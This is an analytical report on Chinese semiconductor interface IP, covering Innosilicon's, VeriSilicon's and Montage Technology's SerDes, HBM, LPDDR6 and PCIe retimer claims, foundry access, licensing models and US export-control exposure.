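In July 2020, Innosilicon announced that Chinese customers had put its DDR4/LPDDR4 and MIPI blocks into volume production on SMIC's 14 nm process (Innosilicon, 2020). This is its strongest claim about a SMIC FinFET process, because it concerns products rather than a test chip. Innosilicon had supported the process quickly, since SMIC had begun volume production at 14 nm only in late 2019. But the rest of the industry already knew these interfaces well. JEDEC had published DDR4 in 2012 and LPDDR4 in 2014.

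The N+1 chip followed three months later. Innosilicon reported that the chip passed every function test at the first attempt. The company also described repeated test iterations, which may have been for raising the yield, as it said it helped SMIC do that. But Innosilicon didn't identify any interface block on the chip or give any speed in the announcement, and a chip can pass its function tests with only slow external connections.

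Innosilicon was also making cryptocurrency mining machines in those years, and mining chips need little bandwidth because they repeat the same calculation on small inputs. In August 2022 TechInsights listed a teardown of the MinerVa, a bitcoin miner whose chip was made on SMIC's 7 nm process. Nothing connects that chip to Innosilicon, but the chip shows that an early product on the process could do without a fast memory or host interface. The N+1 tape-out is good evidence that Innosilicon had early access to SMIC's process, but weak evidence that it had a PCIe 5.0 or HBM PHY working on that process.

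Design & Reuse lists an Innosilicon 32G SerDes with "SMIC 7" among its target processes, along with three from TSMC and four from Samsung, and gives its maturity as "silicon proven and validated". That label covers all eight processes, so the design may not have been proven on SMIC's. The speed matches a PCIe 5.0 lane, but the datasheet describes a configuration for very short links to the Hybrid Memory Cube, a type of stacked memory that the industry has abandoned. A PCIe 5.0 receiver has to cope with much longer and lossier channels. According to the entry, other settings support other protocols, but it doesn't give the channel loss that the PHY can tolerate in any of them.

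Innosilicon lists SMIC versions of its HBM interfaces as separate products. Design & Reuse's *HBM2E/2 Combo PHY&Controller_SMIC* notes that the company delivers its PHYs as finished layouts, so a separate product probably means a separate layout, or at least a plan for one. Neither this listing nor Design & Reuse's *HBM3 PHY&Controller_SMIC*, which covers the next generation, gives a node or a test result. By contrast, Design & Reuse's *HBM2E PHY&Controller*, which doesn't have "SMIC" in its name, describes a silicon-proven block that runs at 3.6 Gb/s per pin.

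The company has also moved newer memory interfaces to older processes. Innosilicon (2025) announced in July that it had deployed LPDDR5X and DDR5 blocks on "global mainstream" 28 and 22 nm processes. DRAM makers were phasing out LPDDR4 and DDR4, so designers of cheap chips needed an interface to newer memory without paying for a newer process. SMIC and several foreign foundries offer 28 nm, and the announcement doesn't indicate which ones Innosilicon used. It also doesn't give the speed at 28 or 22 nm, since the 10 Gb/s quoted for LPDDR5X came from a 12 nm version.

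### Speeds for HBM and SerDes

Innosilicon quickly raised the published speed of its HBM3 block but did not always update the supporting figures to match. An older product page lists 6.4 Gb/s per pin. *芯动科技高性能计算“三件套”IP解决方案行业领先,满足新一代SoC带宽需求* ("Innosilicon's high-performance computing 'trio' of IP leads the industry and meets the bandwidth needs of new chips"), from about 2022, lists 7.2 Gb/s.

A year or so later, Innosilicon advertised 8.4 Gb/s with a bandwidth of 920 GB/s. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1,024-bit interface carries 1,075 GB/s at 8.4 Gb/s and about 920 GB/s at the older speed of 7.2 Gb/s. The test image in the same article shows 6.4 Gb/s. A buyer could reasonably conclude that 6.4 Gb/s was measured and treat any higher speed as a target until Innosilicon supplied data.

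The later page, Innosilicon's *HBM4/3E Combo PHY & Controller*, shows an 8.4 Gb/s HBM3E signal captured by an on-die scope, a circuit that samples the signal inside the chip. The capture implies that Innosilicon had working silicon. For HBM4, the page shows a 10 Gb/s eye diagram, a plot that overlays many bits to show how much margin the receiver has to tell them apart. The caption doesn't specify whether the diagram was simulated or measured. The page also cites DFI 4.0, an older version than the one that covers HBM4, so a customer pairing this PHY with another supplier's controller would have to check the signals carefully.

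Innosilicon's SerDes claims have progressed in a more orderly way. Its 112G SerDes was in development in 2022, and in June 2026 the company described its 112G products as in mass production and sampling, according to Design & Reuse's *INNOSILICON Unveils Full Suite of High-Speed UALink IP*. The company claimed that the design works over channels with up to 40 decibels of loss, which leaves 1% of the original voltage swing, and makes two errors in every 10 billion bits before correction. At 112 Gb/s, that is about 22 wrong bits a second, which error correction can easily handle. But Innosilicon measured the error rate in "typical optical module" use, where the electrical path is usually short, so that figure isn't evidence of performance at 40 decibels.

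The same announcement launches the UALink suite and describes it as widely deployed in "supernodes", large groups of tightly linked accelerators. Wide deployment seems unlikely on the day of launch, and customers are probably already using the 112G PHY under other protocols.

The 224G version had only reached tape-out, and the results Innosilicon cited for it came from simulation and verification. Innosilicon planned to start licensing it in the second half of 2026. A memory PHY might need 8 to 16 months to get from tape-out to proven silicon. If the 224G version takes as long and was taped out shortly before the announcement, its silicon measurements would come in 2027, after the first licences.

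### Which foundry comes first

Innosilicon seems to bring its newest blocks to foreign foundries first. Its announcements for new standards mostly mention TSMC or Samsung, with SMIC appearing later or not at all. Innosilicon (2019) introduced GDDR6 on Samsung's 14 nm process. For LPDDR6, the company named TSMC's N6 and N3 processes in September 2025, eleven weeks after Cadence (2025) announced the tape-out of a block with the same top speed. The January 2026 statement on LPDDR6 lists TSMC and Samsung as foundry partners. Innosilicon's LPDDR6 product page doesn't mention a process.

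In about 2022, Innosilicon said it had taped out blocks at TSMC, Samsung, GlobalFoundries, UMC, Intel, SMIC and Huali, another Chinese foundry. The two more recent LPDDR6 statements don't mention SMIC. One of them was publicity for a TSMC event, where a supplier has no reason to advertise a competing foundry. SMIC has also been on the US Entity List since December 2020, so customers who use it may not want that publicized.

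The evidence is mixed, and two blocks could have reached SMIC soon after TSMC. The 32G SerDes entry lists both foundries, and the HBM3 version for SMIC was in the catalogue by 2024, when the best accelerators still used HBM3 and its faster variant, HBM3E. No block in the table has a date for the same stage at both foundries, so the delay between Innosilicon's versions for each cannot be calculated.

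It isn't surprising that Innosilicon hasn't yet announced an LPDDR6 design for SMIC. If it had begun porting the block to SMIC's N+2 process in September 2025, it would have proven silicon in February 2027 at the low estimate of 17 months. An announcement before then would be unusually fast, unless the company had designed both versions in parallel. In July 2025, Innosilicon said its coming LPDDR6 family would cover 12 nm to 3 nm, a range that includes processes SMIC can offer.

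### LPDDR6 and the claim about domestic tools

The LPDDR6 block has the clearest evidence of commercial demand among the new products. In January 2026, Innosilicon announced that it had signed a contract and delivered the block to "a leading industry client". *Innosilicon ships 14.4 Gbps LPDDR6 IP to its first customers* (Campbell, 2026) reported the same delivery without naming the buyer. *Innosilicon LPDDR6/5X Memory Controller IP Delivered To First Customers* (Mujtaba) reported that the first products were due that year.

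Innosilicon correctly claims that LPDDR6 doubles the bandwidth of LPDDR5X. An LPDDR6 channel has 24 data wires at 14.4 Gb/s, which carry 43.2 GB/s in total, but only 256 of every 288 bits are ordinary data. That leaves 38.4 GB/s, twice the 19.2 GB/s of a 16-wire LPDDR5X channel at 9.6 Gb/s. The company says it delivered to key clients within a few months of a 2024 freeze of the standard, but it describes the January 2026 contract as the first commercial one. JEDEC published LPDDR6 in July 2025, so any earlier deliveries would have been based on a draft.

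A DRAM maker is an unusual customer for this PHY, which goes in the processor that uses the memory, not in the memory chip. The Korean company might want it for a chip to test its own LPDDR6, or for a processor it is designing. Use in a test chip would be a strong technical endorsement, because a DRAM maker would quickly notice a bad interface, but it would bring in few royalties. Neither use would require a Chinese foundry.

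The August article that mentioned the Korean customer also reports that Innosilicon relies heavily on China's domestic supply chain and that its LPDDR6 block is "produced entirely with the domestically available toolset". The hardware site Wccftech published the article, and Design & Reuse reposted its opening. The reporter doesn't attribute the toolset claim to anyone at Innosilicon or name any tool.

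The phrase "domestically available" tools could mean that engineers used only Chinese design software, which would be an important result for a 14.4 Gb/s PHY. Read literally, it covers any tool a company in China can buy, including American software. Innosilicon could probably use American software throughout its work on LPDDR6, except during the brief restriction on sales in 2025.

The known versions of the block make the stronger reading less likely. Before TSMC manufactures a layout, the designer has to check it with rule files that TSMC writes for particular programs, most of them American. An all-Chinese toolset would be more plausible for a SMIC version, which Innosilicon has not announced. The article's headline, "fully-domestic produced", can't apply to the manufacture of an N3 block either, because N3 wafers come from Taiwan.

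Innosilicon itself uses "domestic" more loosely. In its January statement, the company called the contract the first commercial deal for "domestic LPDDR6 interface IP", meaning that a Chinese company designed the block. Mujtaba wrote that month that the block had gone to domestic customers, which is a different claim. The safest interpretation of the August report is that Chinese engineers designed the LPDDR6 block in China. It is still unclear whether they used Synopsys or Cadence software.

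### Outside evidence

A foundry listing would help most, because the foundry controls its own catalogue. The Malaysian supplier SkyeChip (2026) announced in May that Samsung had listed its HBM4/HBM3E PHY for a named 4 nm-class process on Samsung Foundry CONNECT, the foundry's platform for outside IP. Such a listing specifies the standard and process, though it doesn't prove that the block works in a customer's chip. Innosilicon's nearest equivalent is a place at TSMC's 2025 Open Innovation Platform forum, where it was due to present a paper on its LPDDR6/5X block. TSMC's willingness to host the paper suggests a working relationship, but this is still a supplier's presentation at a trade event. A circuits conference paper would normally include the measured power, error rate and a die photograph, but Innosilicon appears not to have presented one on its HBM or LPDDR6 PHYs.

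An entry on PCI-SIG's Integrators List would show that an Innosilicon PCIe 5.0 or 6.0 design had passed compliance testing, but the company's announcements cite no entry for either version. Innosilicon says its UALink transmitter and receiver passed protocol compliance testing, but does not name the laboratory or the test programme.

Design & Reuse carries Innosilicon's report of LPDDR5X running at 10 Gb/s across a circuit board, faster than the standard's 8.533 Gb/s at the time. HotHardware's *Innosilicon First To Ship LPDDR6 Memory IP At Blistering 14.4Gbps Speeds* reproduces an oscilloscope image of clean LPDDR6 signals across 10,537 waveforms. If each waveform contained ten bits, that would be about 105,000 bits without a visible fault, enough to rule out error rates above roughly three in 100,000. A memory interface needs an error rate many orders of magnitude lower. The image makes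 it likely that a working transmitter exists, but not that the block is ready for production.

Innosilicon has named AMD, Microsoft, Amazon and Qualcomm as clients, along with the Chinese chip designers Rockchip, Allwinner and Ingenic, but it hasn't said which blocks they bought. HotHardware points out that AMD and Qualcomm usually design their own memory controllers and PHYs, so they may have bought something less advanced from Innosilicon. The company's total of more than 10 billion chips is also weak evidence of how advanced its designs are, because a chip with a simple display interface counts as much as one with an HBM PHY.

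An independent laboratory could test one claim fairly cheaply by opening a Fenghua graphics card. The memory chips would show whether the card uses GDDR6 or GDDR6X, test equipment could measure the memory speed, and a cross-section of the processor would identify the foundry. A card that ran at the advertised speed would confirm that the memory interface works in a real product, but it wouldn't confirm the HBM or LPDDR6 blocks.

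### Exposure to export controls

Innosilicon's appearance at TSMC's forum suggests that it was not on the Entity List in September 2025, because TSMC would have had difficulty sharing process technology with a listed company. A listing would hurt Innosilicon badly because its newest memory block depends on TSMC's process data and test wafers. Samsung, its other named partner, also relies on American equipment and would face similar limits. US limits on HBM exports also make it harder to get memory stacks for testing an HBM4 PHY.

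US export controls already affect Innosilicon's Chinese customers. In January 2025, the Commerce Department told foundries to presume that any logic chip ordered at 16 nm or below was a restricted AI processor, unless an approved company vouched for its design or confirmed that it had fewer than a set number of transistors. A Chinese designer of large accelerators could therefore license Innosilicon's LPDDR6 block for N3 and still be unable to have the chip made.

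## VeriSilicon and designs that came by foreign licence

VeriSilicon, a Shanghai company, is mainland China's largest supplier of chip IP, but it is not an obvious replacement for Synopsys and Cadence. It earns most of its IP revenue from processor designs, and the most advanced SMIC process it names for its interface blocks is 28 nm. It also buys IP from both American firms. Western designs can reach Chinese companies by other routes, such as joint ventures and licences that hand over editable design files. The route determines what the buyer still has if the supplier later withdraws.

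### A small share of world revenue

VeriSilicon's draft prospectus on HKEXnews ranks the world's IP suppliers by 2025 revenue but replaces its rivals' names with letters. The footnotes give each company's founding year, home country and stock exchange, enough to identify the main ones. Company E, founded in Britain in 1990 and dominant in processor architecture, must be Arm. Companies H and I, American suppliers of design software founded in 1986 and 1988, fit Synopsys and Cadence, and Company J fits Rambus. Company L, a British connectivity specialist that a larger chip company bought in 2025, fits Alphawave, which Qualcomm bought.

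| Supplier | 2025 IP revenue | World share | Main business in IP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | $4.25 billion | 44.8% | Processors |
| Synopsys | $1.75 billion | 18.5% | Interfaces and other physical blocks |
| Cadence | $0.74 billion | 7.8% | Interfaces and other physical blocks |
| Rambus | $0.28 billion | 2.9% | Memory interfaces and connectivity |
| Alphawave | $0.15 billion | 1.6% | Connectivity |
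| VeriSilicon | $0.11 billion | 1.2% | Mostly digital blocks |

VeriSilicon ties for eighth place, with a 1.2% share. It paid the consultancy that compiled the ranking, but the share is so small that the payment probably didn't inflate it.

These shares cover every kind of IP, so they don't measure the interface market. VeriSilicon's *2025年年度报告* ("2025 Annual Report") gives a rough ceiling for what the company earns from interfaces. It earned 782 million yuan from IP in 2025, about 65% of it from graphics, neural-network and video processors. The other 35%, or about $39 million, came from interfaces, three more processor families, and radio and analogue blocks. Alphawave earned about four times that ceiling.

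The ceiling excludes interfaces that VeriSilicon builds into custom chips. Designing chips for customers and arranging their manufacture brought in 75% of its revenue, and the company counts blocks made to order for those chips as design work. Still, VeriSilicon also spends more on processor research than on interface research. In 2025 it spent 53 million yuan on its main interface project, 6.5% of its spending on the projects it lists, and 176 million on a new graphics processor. It rates the graphics, video and neural-network projects "internationally advanced" but the interface project only "domestically advanced".

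### What the interface catalogue contains

VeriSilicon's catalogue looks broader in its marketing than in its annual report. *Mainstream High-Speed Interface IP for Multiple Applications Scenarios* claims that the company's portfolio fully covers the advanced processes of the major foundries. The annual report lists PHYs and controllers for UCIe, USB, MIPI and HDMI; PHYs for DisplayPort and PCIe; and high-speed SerDes. The list gives no version or speed for PCIe and doesn't include HBM.

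The processes it names for these blocks are:

- SMIC at 28, 40 and 55 nm
- Samsung at 4, 8, 14 and 28 nm
- TSMC at 12 nm
- 22 and 28 nm FD-SOI, a type of process that uses a thin insulating layer to save power

The list ends with "etc.", so VeriSilicon may have blocks for other processes. But VeriSilicon openly names SMIC's older processes, and it would have good commercial reason to advertise a block for SMIC's 14 nm or 7 nm-class process if it had one.

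The report gives more detail on the blocks under development. The stages below are VeriSilicon's own claims.

| Block | Process | Stage claimed |
|---|---|---|
| UCIe PHY | 14 nm and 4 nm, foundry not named | Silicon-proven |
| UCIe PHY with controller | Not named | Silicon-proven, customer tape-out to follow |
| High-speed SerDes | Not named | Taped out |
| MIPI C/D-PHY | Not named | In customers' driver-assistance chips |
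| MIPI A-PHY, for long cables in cars | Not named | Taped out |
| General interface and analogue blocks | GlobalFoundries 22 nm FD-SOI | Silicon-proven, most in volume production |
| LPDDR PHY and controller | Not named | Planned |

VeriSilicon says its IP comes from its own core technology. Of the blocks in the table, GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, has certified the 22 nm ones, and TÜV Nord, a German inspection company, has issued a safety certificate for the MIPI C/D-PHY. These certifications support the claim that the blocks work, but do not establish who designed the circuits.

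The UCIe PHY is the most relevant block for AI accelerators. Samsung probably made the 14 nm and 4 nm test chips, because it is the only foundry for which VeriSilicon lists interface blocks at either node. No mainland Chinese foundry offers a 4 nm process. SMIC could in principle have made the 14 nm chip, but nothing in VeriSilicon's list supports that.

### The UCIe PHY and its resemblance to Alphawave's

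VeriSilicon's *Die-to-Die (D2D) Interface for Chiplet Application* lists a top speed of 24 Gb/s per pin for the UCIe PHY, while UCIe 1.1, the version of the standard it cites, allows 32 Gb/s. Each module has 16 data pins in each direction, so its raw bandwidth is 16 × 24 ÷ 8 = 48 GB/s each way. Four modules, the largest configuration, carry 192 GB/s each way.

That is enough to connect a compute die to a separate die for external links. A sixteen-lane PCIe 5.0 link carries 63 GB/s each way, which two modules could handle. Splitting one large processor across several dies usually takes much more bandwidth. Rebellions quotes 1 TB/s for each UCIe channel on its Rebel100, which is well over twice what VeriSilicon's four modules carry, even if that figure counts both directions.

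VeriSilicon's page covers only standard packages, which connect dies through ordinary package wiring and have 16 data wires per module in each direction. UCIe allows 64 when the package has finer wiring, such as a silicon interposer. The page gives power at 16 Gb/s per wire, where the PHY uses less than 1.2 picojoules per bit, or up to 0.31 watts for a module sending 256 billion bits a second. A buyer would need to ask for the figure at the full speed of 24 Gb/s.

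VeriSilicon's description of its PHY is nearly the same as the description of Alphawave's UCIe PHY, AresCORE, in Siemens' *AresCORE UCIe D2D PHY IP from Alphawave Semi*. Both companies call their product "market-leading", stress its low power and latency, and describe connections between two dies in almost identical phrases. Alphawave Semi's *Partnerships* also lists VeriSilicon as an ecosystem partner. Together, these facts might suggest that VeriSilicon is selling Alphawave's circuit under its own name.

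The evidence for that is weak. VeriSilicon calls the UCIe PHY self-developed in its annual report, for which its directors accept legal liability, whereas anyone can imitate marketing copy. The products' published specifications also differ, since AresCORE supports silicon interposers and other advanced packaging. The partnership may not have involved UCIe. Alphawave's page still presents PLDA, a designer of PCIe controllers, as an independent company, although Rambus bought it in 2021. That suggests the page predates UCIe, which appeared in 2022.

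A company could call a design "self-developed" even if it began with licensed material, so this evidence doesn't rule out a connection to Alphawave. But without a contract or a technical comparison, there is no good reason to call the PHY an Alphawave design.

### VeriSilicon's own suppliers

VeriSilicon does use Western IP elsewhere. It reports that Synopsys and Cadence were its main suppliers of both IP and design software in 2025 and warns that its business would suffer if both stopped supplying it. Synopsys lists VeriSilicon as a partner in its IP OEM programme.

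VeriSilicon's annual report lists 67 million yuan of "direct materials" as a cost of earning its licence fees, equal to a tenth of those fees. Across the company, direct materials are mainly wafers and third-party IP. Licensing a design requires few wafers, if any, so most of the 67 million yuan probably went to other IP suppliers. The accounts don't show which blocks VeriSilicon bought.

A custom AI chip from VeriSilicon may therefore contain American interfaces. For example, the company has designed CoWoS packaging for a customer's AI chip. CoWoS is TSMC's method of joining dies on an interposer, and accelerators generally use it to connect a processor to HBM. If this chip uses it that way, its HBM PHY probably came from another supplier, since VeriSilicon's interface list doesn't include one.

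Owning a design doesn't fully protect VeriSilicon from export controls either. It got its graphics technology by buying the American company Vivante in 2016. VeriSilicon warns that if the US government put it on the Entity List, Vivante and another overseas subsidiary could not sell products containing US-patented technology to their Shanghai parent. They would face the same restriction when selling to any Chinese customer on the list.

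### VeriSyno and the older mainland processes

The main business of VeriSilicon's associate company, VeriSyno (芯思原), is closer to the problem that Chinese chip designers face. VeriSyno was founded in September 2018 and is based in Hefei, according to Design & Reuse's *VeriSyno Microelectronics Co., Ltd. IP Catalog*. It works with local foundries to port mature interface blocks to 22, 28, 40 and 55 nm processes. The catalogue lists 25 products, and the company's blocks cover DDR, PCIe, USB, HDMI, MIPI and SATA. The company profile doesn't name the foundries or give the generations of DDR and PCIe.

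The profile also doesn't name VeriSyno's founders or the original designers of the blocks it ports. The company's name seems to combine VeriSilicon and Synopsys in both English and Chinese, since the character 思 in its Chinese name also appears in Synopsys' Chinese name, 新思科技. This suggests Synopsys may have a role, but it doesn't show that Synopsys owns shares or supplied the designs.

VeriSilicon's chairman, Wayne Dai, has also chaired VeriSyno since 2018, and another VeriSilicon executive joined VeriSyno's board in 2025. VeriSilicon lists possible conflicts of interest between the two companies as a business risk.

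VeriSyno is small and in financial trouble. In 2025 it lost 25 million yuan on revenue of 38 million, according to the annual report. At year-end it had assets of 21 million yuan and liabilities of about 78 million. It can continue if its shareholders or lenders keep supporting it, but a customer that needs several years of technical help would have to consider the risk that this support ends. The results suggest that moving mature interfaces to mainland processes is not yet profitable for VeriSyno, even with strong political demand for domestic chips.

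VeriSilicon's blocks can't go directly into a compute die made on SMIC's N+2 process, but they might still be useful in an accelerator made of several dies. An illustration in its draft prospectus on HKEXnews shows a package in which the PCIe and SerDes dies use a 22 nm process and the accelerator die uses 7 to 12 nm. With that arrangement, a designer could keep the host link on an older mainland process and port only a die-to-die PHY to N+2.

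This would avoid one difficult port, but the older process limits the speed of the external link. At 22 nm, a PHY for PCIe 3.0 or 4.0 is much easier to build than one for PCIe 5.0 or 6.0. The designer would also need a die-to-die PHY, and VeriSilicon has not announced one on N+2. Memory would remain a problem, since neither VeriSilicon's list nor VeriSyno's profile includes an HBM PHY.

### What remains when a supplier leaves

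A hard IP licence usually doesn't include editable circuit diagrams. If the supplier withdraws, the buyer can often keep making chips that already contain the block, provided the contract and the foundry allow it. But the buyer can't easily fix faults in the PHY, port it to another process or raise its speed. Even if the supplier stays, technical support may not last long. VeriSilicon's own customers usually get one year of support after delivery and can pay to extend it.

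The buyer is better off with soft IP, because engineers with the right to modify the source code can fix a controller themselves. They still need a PHY and have to implement the next version of the protocol themselves.

When a Chinese IP supplier relies on a foreign licence, as Akrostar reportedly does with Synopsys, its customers depend on the foreign licensor too. Their contract and support engineers may be Chinese, but perhaps only the original designer can make major changes.

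A joint venture can give a Chinese company more independence if it passes on skills as well as design files. The ability of WiseWave, Alphawave's Chinese venture, to continue alone depends on whether Alphawave gave it circuit diagrams and source code, allowed it to modify and resell the designs, and made those rights permanent. Its engineers could probably maintain an Alphawave SerDes, and might manage to port it, if they had already changed and tested it. If they had only integrated finished layouts, WiseWave would be in much the same position as any other licensee.

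Qualcomm's purchase of Alphawave makes those terms more important. A sale of the parent company doesn't normally cancel existing licences, but a contract can allow termination when ownership changes. Qualcomm makes most of its money from chips and patents, so it may see less value than an independent IP supplier would in helping a Chinese venture develop its next SerDes. Even if WiseWave keeps its existing rights, it could fall behind, because a licence for a 112G design doesn't cover a later 224G one unless the contract includes it.

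### White-box licences

A white-box licence gives the buyer editable design data. For a SerDes, a complete package would include circuit diagrams, the layout database, source code for the digital logic, firmware and test benches. The buyer can then inspect, correct and adapt the block without waiting for the supplier.

T2M, a German-based IP dealer with staff in China, promoted this kind of licence to Chinese chip designers in October 2026. Its announcement on Design & Reuse, *Silicon-Proven 112G SerDes IP Core with WhiteBox Licensing*, offers a white-box 112G SerDes for TSMC's 5 nm process. T2M planned to discuss the licences with buyers at a trade fair in Beijing on 19 and 20 November.

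T2M's offer doesn't specify which files the buyer would get, and "white box" has no fixed meaning, so the term doesn't guarantee a complete set. T2M sells designs from partner companies but doesn't identify the company behind this one. It calls the SerDes silicon-proven without giving an error rate or channel loss. Access to a circuit diagram doesn't by itself include the right to modify the circuit or license the result to others, so a buyer who wants to do either needs a contract that permits it.

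A buyer with a complete package and broad rights could keep using the 5 nm block after T2M or its partner withdrew, and could repair faults and change the number of lanes. But it would still need TSMC to manufacture the chip, which US rules make difficult for Chinese AI accelerators. It would also need TSMC's permission to use the foundry's confidential device models and layout rules.

Moving the SerDes to SMIC's N+2 process would be a large project. At 112 Gb/s with PAM4, each symbol lasts about 18 picoseconds, less than a sixth of the bit time in an 8,533 Mb/s LPDDR5X interface. The estimate of 17 to 36 months for porting an LPDDR5X PHY was also for engineers working on their own design. A white-box buyer would first have to learn another company's design, so its port would probably take longer.

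The speed is achievable at about that node, as the Zhejiang University team's 7 nm receiver shows. A white-box design would also spare a new team from inventing the architecture, which could save years. The buyer would still need design software to open and change the files. Circuit diagrams and layouts are often stored in formats tied to American tools, so another halt in software sales like the one in 2025 could interrupt the work even if the buyer owned every file.

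Export controls can apply to the design data too. US rules may still cover a design sold by a German company if it contains controlled American technology, and a buyer on the Entity List would have the most difficulty. For a company that can buy freely, the contract and the quality of the files matter more than these controls.

The 5 nm block is also limited to very short reach: it is a SerDes suited to connecting a chip to a nearby optical module. Accelerators that communicate across a server or through long copper cables need a receiver that can handle more loss. T2M also offers an extra-long-reach 112G SerDes for TSMC's 7 nm process, which would be a closer match in both reach and transistor generation for a designer hoping to move to SMIC. However, T2M applies the white-box label only to the 5 nm version.

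## Montage Technology

Montage Technology, a Shanghai chip designer, develops its own SerDes but sells it inside finished chips instead of licensing it. Montage is therefore a better test of Chinese SerDes skill than Innosilicon or VeriSilicon, because its chips have to work with other companies' processors and memory before anyone buys them in quantity, while a licensed block can stay in a catalogue for years without a published measurement. Montage's newest PCIe retimer, a chip that refreshes a weakened signal partway along a link, runs at PCIe 6.0 speed and has passed PCI-SIG's tests. Customers were still testing it in November 2026. Accelerator designers apparently can't license the SerDes inside it.

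### Revenue and market share

Montage Technology's *Annual Report 2025* gives revenue of 5.46 billion yuan (about $770 million), up 50% in a year. Interconnect chips brought in 94.2% of it, and Jintide, a line of server processors and encryption chips, brought in 5.6%. The remaining 0.2%, less than 10 million yuan, is probably rent, because the matching cost in the accounts is depreciation on investment property. Licence fees could therefore have made up only a tiny share of revenue. Revenue grew 33% in the first nine months of 2026, according to CFi.CN's *澜起科技Q4订单饱满 PCIe6/CXL新品放量在即* (2026) ("Montage's fourth-quarter orders are full, and volume is near for new PCIe 6 and CXL products").

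Montage leads the world in memory interconnect chips, with 36.8% of 2024 revenue, according to the consultancy Frost & Sullivan. TrendForce's *Global Memory Interconnect Leader Montage Technology Rides AI Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that Montage's Hong Kong listing prospectus also ranked it first and that its main customers include Intel, AMD and Samsung.

Montage is much weaker in PCIe retimers, where the SerDes matters most. It ranked second in 2024 with 10.9% of the market. The top two suppliers held 96.9%, so the leader, almost certainly the American company Astera Labs, had 86%. Frost & Sullivan estimated the whole retimer market at about $395 million, so Montage's share was worth about $43 million, or roughly 9% of its interconnect revenue that year. Most of Montage's success therefore comes from memory chips, which use different circuits.

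### What the memory chips do

A server memory module carries many DRAM chips, and it would be difficult for a processor to drive commands to all of them directly. A registering clock driver (RCD) on the module receives the processor's commands, addresses and clock and passes clean copies to the DRAM. On an ordinary server module, the data doesn't go through the RCD. So when Montage rates an RCD at 8,000 MT/s (million transfers a second), the figure is the speed of the module the RCD supports and doesn't show that Montage has built a data path that fast.

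Montage's data buffers for the MRDIMM, a newer type of memory module, are better evidence. Each module has ten buffers, and each buffer reads two groups of DRAM at once and merges their data into a single stream at twice the speed. Montage's second-generation buffers run at 12,800 MT/s, so each bit lasts 78 picoseconds, two-thirds as long as in an 8,533 Mb/s LPDDR5X interface. The company reports that shipments have grown significantly since late 2025. Only one other supplier sells the first-generation version.

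Makers of processors, memory and servers all test the function, speed, power and stability of these chips before the chips can sell in volume, according to a Chinese summary of Montage's accounts (Montage Technology, 2026). This takes time, and TechNode's *Montage Technology mass-produces fifth-generation DDR5 RCD chip at 8,000 MT/s* (2026) reports that mass production of the fifth-generation RCD began almost two years after its launch in the last quarter of 2024. Customers had received samples of the sixth generation, for 9,200 MT/s, in June (Li, 2026, *Montage Tech samples 9200 MT/s DDR5 RCD06 chip*). Renesas of Japan and Rambus are the other main suppliers of DDR5 interface chips.

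Montage also makes controllers for CXL, a protocol that runs over PCIe's physical layer and lets a processor use memory on a separate card. The controller has both a PCIe interface and a DDR interface, two of the blocks that an accelerator might need. In January 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix joined the list of CXL 2.0-compliant suppliers, and the products they had tested contained Montage's controllers.

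Montage sent customers samples of the CXL 3.1 version in September 2025. It has two DDR5 channels and eight lanes at 64 GT/s on a PCIe 6.2 PHY that Montage designed itself. A CXL 3.2 version entered pilot production in 2026, according to *Montage brings CXL 3.2 memory expansion to AI data centres* (Li, 2026). The worldwide market for CXL chips was only about $12 million in 2025, so these controllers are evidence of design skill but not yet of large-scale manufacture.

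### The PCIe 6.x retimer

PCIe signals weaken as they cross a circuit board, especially at higher frequencies. Servers have stayed about the same size while PCIe has become faster, so the losses have grown. A retimer recovers the bits partway along the link and sends them again at full strength with a fresh clock. A simple amplifier would boost the noise along with the signal. A server with eight GPUs typically needs 8 to 16 retimers, according to Montage Technology, and some Chinese AI servers have 24.

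The table compares Montage's three retimer generations with Marvell's PCIe 6 retimer. The fourth column gives each company's loss figure as the share of the transmitted voltage that reaches the receiver.

| Retimer | Speed per lane | Loss claimed | Voltage left | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montage PCIe 4.0 | 16 GT/s | 28 dB | 4.0% | Mass production |
| Montage PCIe 5.0 | 32 GT/s | 36 dB | 1.6% | Mass production |
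| Montage PCIe 6.x | 64 GT/s | 43 dB | 0.7% | Customer tests, November 2026 |
| Marvell PCIe 6 | 64 GT/s | 40 dB | 1.0% | In server makers' platforms, December 2025 |

Montage's PCIe 6.x part, the M88RT61632, has sixteen lanes, which carry 128 GB/s in each direction before overhead. It uses the company's own PAM4 SerDes and supports a link budget of up to 43 decibels, according to StorageNewsletter's *Montage Technology Sampling PCIe 6.x/CXL 3.x Retimer Chips*. The conversion from decibels is:

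voltage ratio = 10^(−loss in dB ÷ 20)

A loss of 43 decibels reduces the signal's voltage to one part in 141, so a 1-volt swing at the transmitter arrives as about 7 millivolts. PAM4 divides that swing among four levels, so neighbouring levels are only 2.4 millivolts apart. On a PCIe 5.0 link, which uses two levels, the gap would be 16 millivolts after 36 decibels of loss. Both links send 32 billion symbols a second, so the newer receiver has to resolve a gap almost seven times smaller in the same time. These figures apply to the fastest part of the signal. Slower parts lose less, and equalisers in the transmitter and receiver correct the difference.

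For PCIe 4.0 and 5.0, Montage's figures only match the signal loss that the standards allow for. The PCIe 6.0 standard allows for about 32 decibels, because four-level signals are harder to recover, so a receiver that handled the 43 decibels Montage cites would have a large margin. But the sampling announcement doesn't give an error rate, temperature or test channel for that figure, and "up to" 43 decibels could be the result for a good chip in low-noise lab conditions.

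### From samples to volume

Montage began sending samples to customers in January 2025. A year later it launched a design, developed with Chinese cable makers, for active electrical cables, which are copper cables with retimers in their connectors. The cable passed interoperability tests with processors, accelerators, switches and network cards, according to StorageNewsletter's *Montage Technology Launches PCIe 6.x/CXL 3.x AEC Solution*, which doesn't name the devices.

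Stronger evidence came on 24 August 2026, when Montage announced that the retimer had passed PCI-SIG's certification and joined its official supplier list. Yicai's *澜起科技Retimer芯片入选PCI-SIG供应商名录* (2026) ("Montage's retimer chip joins PCI-SIG's supplier list") reported the announcement.

The certified chip may not be the one Montage will sell in volume. The company taped out the production version in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai's *澜起科技：预计第四季度交付的互连类芯片在手订单金额为25亿元~27.9亿元* (2026) ("Montage: orders in hand for interconnect chips due in the fourth quarter total 2.5 to 2.79 billion yuan"). Wafers on a process of this class take about four months to make, so a chip taped out in January could have been made and tested before August. If the tape-out was in June, PCI-SIG must have tested an earlier version.

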